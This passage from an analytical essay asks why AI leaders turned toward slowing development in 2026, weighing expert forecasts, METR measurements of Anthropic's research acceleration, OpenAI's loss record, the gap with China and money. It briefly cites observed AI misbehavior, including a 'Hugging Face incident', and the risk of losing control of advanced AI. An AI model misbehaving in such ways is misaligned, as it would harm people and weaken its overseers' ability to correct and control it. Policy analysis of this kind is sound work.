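| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
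| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The last two rows do not continue the series above them. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the implied chance by 2050 is closer to 40%. Wording also matters, since the date in the 2023 survey moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. The dates are therefore unreliable, but a 13-year change in answers to the same question probably reflects a real change in expectations.

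That change is at best a weak explanation for the events of 2023. The researchers answered in the fall, months after Altman's Senate testimony, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 more likely influenced both their answers and his testimony. Expecting earlier dates also did not lead researchers to agree on restraint. Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, stayed at 5%.

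In 2025, while the US government was adopting the language of a race, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later, according to FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters. Two people are a small sample, but their forecasts don't support the idea that shortening timelines drove American policy.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated software engineering forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. The group's big revision came in November, two months after the company leaders' calls. By then the group had long since proposed a compulsory pause, so the new forecast made its existing case for restraint more urgent.

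The wider expert panel gave even less warning of what happened in September. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May, before the survey closed. If general expert opinion had driven the calls to slow down, those calls would have come later, or not at all.

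### How fast AI was improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared straight and curved trends by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mostly because of models trained to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, dates a similar change to about 2024. The doubling time for the length of task that models could complete fell from seven months to three and a half, which raised growth from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold.

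This faster trend could in principle explain the turn toward dominance in 2024, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, after Altman's article and only a month before Amodei's essay. METR's early evidence of the faster trend rested on six data points. Company leaders may have seen the change coming from work inside their own laboratories, but they could not have learned of it from public measurements.

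Measured trends match the changes of position much more closely in 2026. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

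METR published this eight weeks after Amodei's essay, but Anthropic already had its own figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In February it had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR (2026) later found the argument inadequately supported. The company's assessment therefore seems to have changed between February and August, and its chief executive asked for a slowdown in September.

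Outsiders had far less reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as METR's report implied.

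#### What a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each contributed one unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must now contribute three units, which means algorithmic research has become three times as fast.

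Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experimental computing power. If computing power stays the same, tripling output takes nine times the labor. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report about 12 times.

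The estimate is fragile. When METR included models from every developer, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one, which may mean that Anthropic's past scores understated its models' abilities. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated. In July, METR (2026) had also urged great caution about self-reported productivity gains, which then ranged from about two to four times.

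#### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, before developers train it further with rewards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki (2026) reported OpenAI's record of this loss for its models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

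This doesn't necessarily mean that AI was doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows the same break. Loss also doesn't measure gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

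The loss record is better understood as a result of the leaders' change of position. Pachocki published it to help companies agree on limits, and in December Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Before September, OpenAI's leaders could see the loss record, but nobody outside the company could.

### How far behind China was

Estimates of how far China trails the American frontier depend on what people measure. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used votes from people who compared two anonymous answers and picked the better one. By that measure, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. US government testers gave DeepSeek's V3.1 harder tasks in September 2025 and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.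 Researchers at Epoch measured the delay instead, and found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

These results are compatible, because two models can be equally pleasant to talk to while only one is good at hacking. All three comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they may understate the American lead.

The voting data fit the turn toward dominance in 2024 reasonably well, since the gap between American and Chinese models was closing when Altman warned that America's lead was not guaranteed. Chinese models were still close behind in 2026, by three to six months according to commentators, but the same leaders then asked for a slower pace. A close rival can make a government want to move faster or doubt that it can win, and the size of the gap does not show which effect it will have.

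### Money and the language of racing

The companies' financial interests grew almost continuously. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $157 billion in October 2024. Its reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These increases show that the federal government mattered more to both companies, but the totals don't distinguish lobbying for power plants, which OpenAI needed, from lobbying for chip controls, which Anthropic supported.

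Revenue also grew faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A slowdown therefore put more money at risk in 2026 than it would have in 2024. This counts against a simple financial motive, although Anthropic may still have wanted to protect its lead.

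Word counts might show when the race framing spread. *Mainframes*, a 2020 CSET study, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The number of web pages that mentioned an "AI arms race" also rose before 2018, which may likewise partly reflect growing interest in AI. *Mainframes* came out before ChatGPT, so it does not cover any of the later changes. To measure those, someone would have to code the same leaders' speeches from 2023 to 2026, preferably without knowing the dates of the speeches.

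### Why short timelines can support either side

In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected powerful AI within a few years and wanted democracies to get ahead. In 2026, Amodei and the AI Futures Project expected it even sooner and wanted to slow down. The forecasts moved toward earlier dates both times, so something else must have determined whether they wanted to get ahead or slow down.

Consider a company or government deciding whether to slow down for a year. Four quantities matter:

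- *r* is the chance of losing control of advanced AI at the present pace.
- *f* is the fraction of that risk that an extra year of safety work would remove.
- *q* is how much the delay raises the chance that a hostile rival gets there first.
- *h* is how bad that would be, where 1 means as bad as losing control.

Slowing down is better when *rf* > *qh*. The numbers below are invented, with *h* fixed at 0.5.

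| Situation | *r* | *f* | *q* | Benefit (*rf*) | Cost (*qh*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 15% | Continue |
| The danger looks worse | 60% | 5% | 30% | 3% | 15% | Continue |
| Extra time becomes useful | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 15% | Continue |
| Both change | 40% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | Slow down |
| Time is useful and the rival slows too | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% | Slow down |

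The inequality does not include the arrival date. A short timeline makes the choice urgent, but it brings both dangers closer. The date can still affect the quantities in the inequality. Close to the arrival of dangerous AI, researchers have more realistic systems to study, which raises *f*, but there is less time to negotiate and build inspections, which makes it harder to reduce *q*.

Observed misbehavior is the most likely reason the balance changed for Amodei. His call in early 2025 for a convincing demonstration of danger is better evidence of this than an explanation he gave only after changing his mind. In the second row, with *f* at 5%, even certain disaster would not justify slowing down, so alarm alone is not enough. The Hugging Face incident could raise both *r* and *f*, because it made the danger more credible and gave researchers faults to investigate.

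A more secure lead over China does not explain the change, since public estimates show no lasting increase in the gap. *h* would have fallen if Amodei had stopped fearing autocracy, but he did not. Support from Altman and Musk made it less damaging to lose ground to American competitors, but not to Chinese ones.

People draw different conclusions from the danger of theft. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security so that China could not steal America's lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. If so, racing ahead may also give China what it needs, and slowing down gives up less than the size of the lead suggests. Someone who believes the laboratories can be secured in time would give *q* a higher value and might still choose to race.
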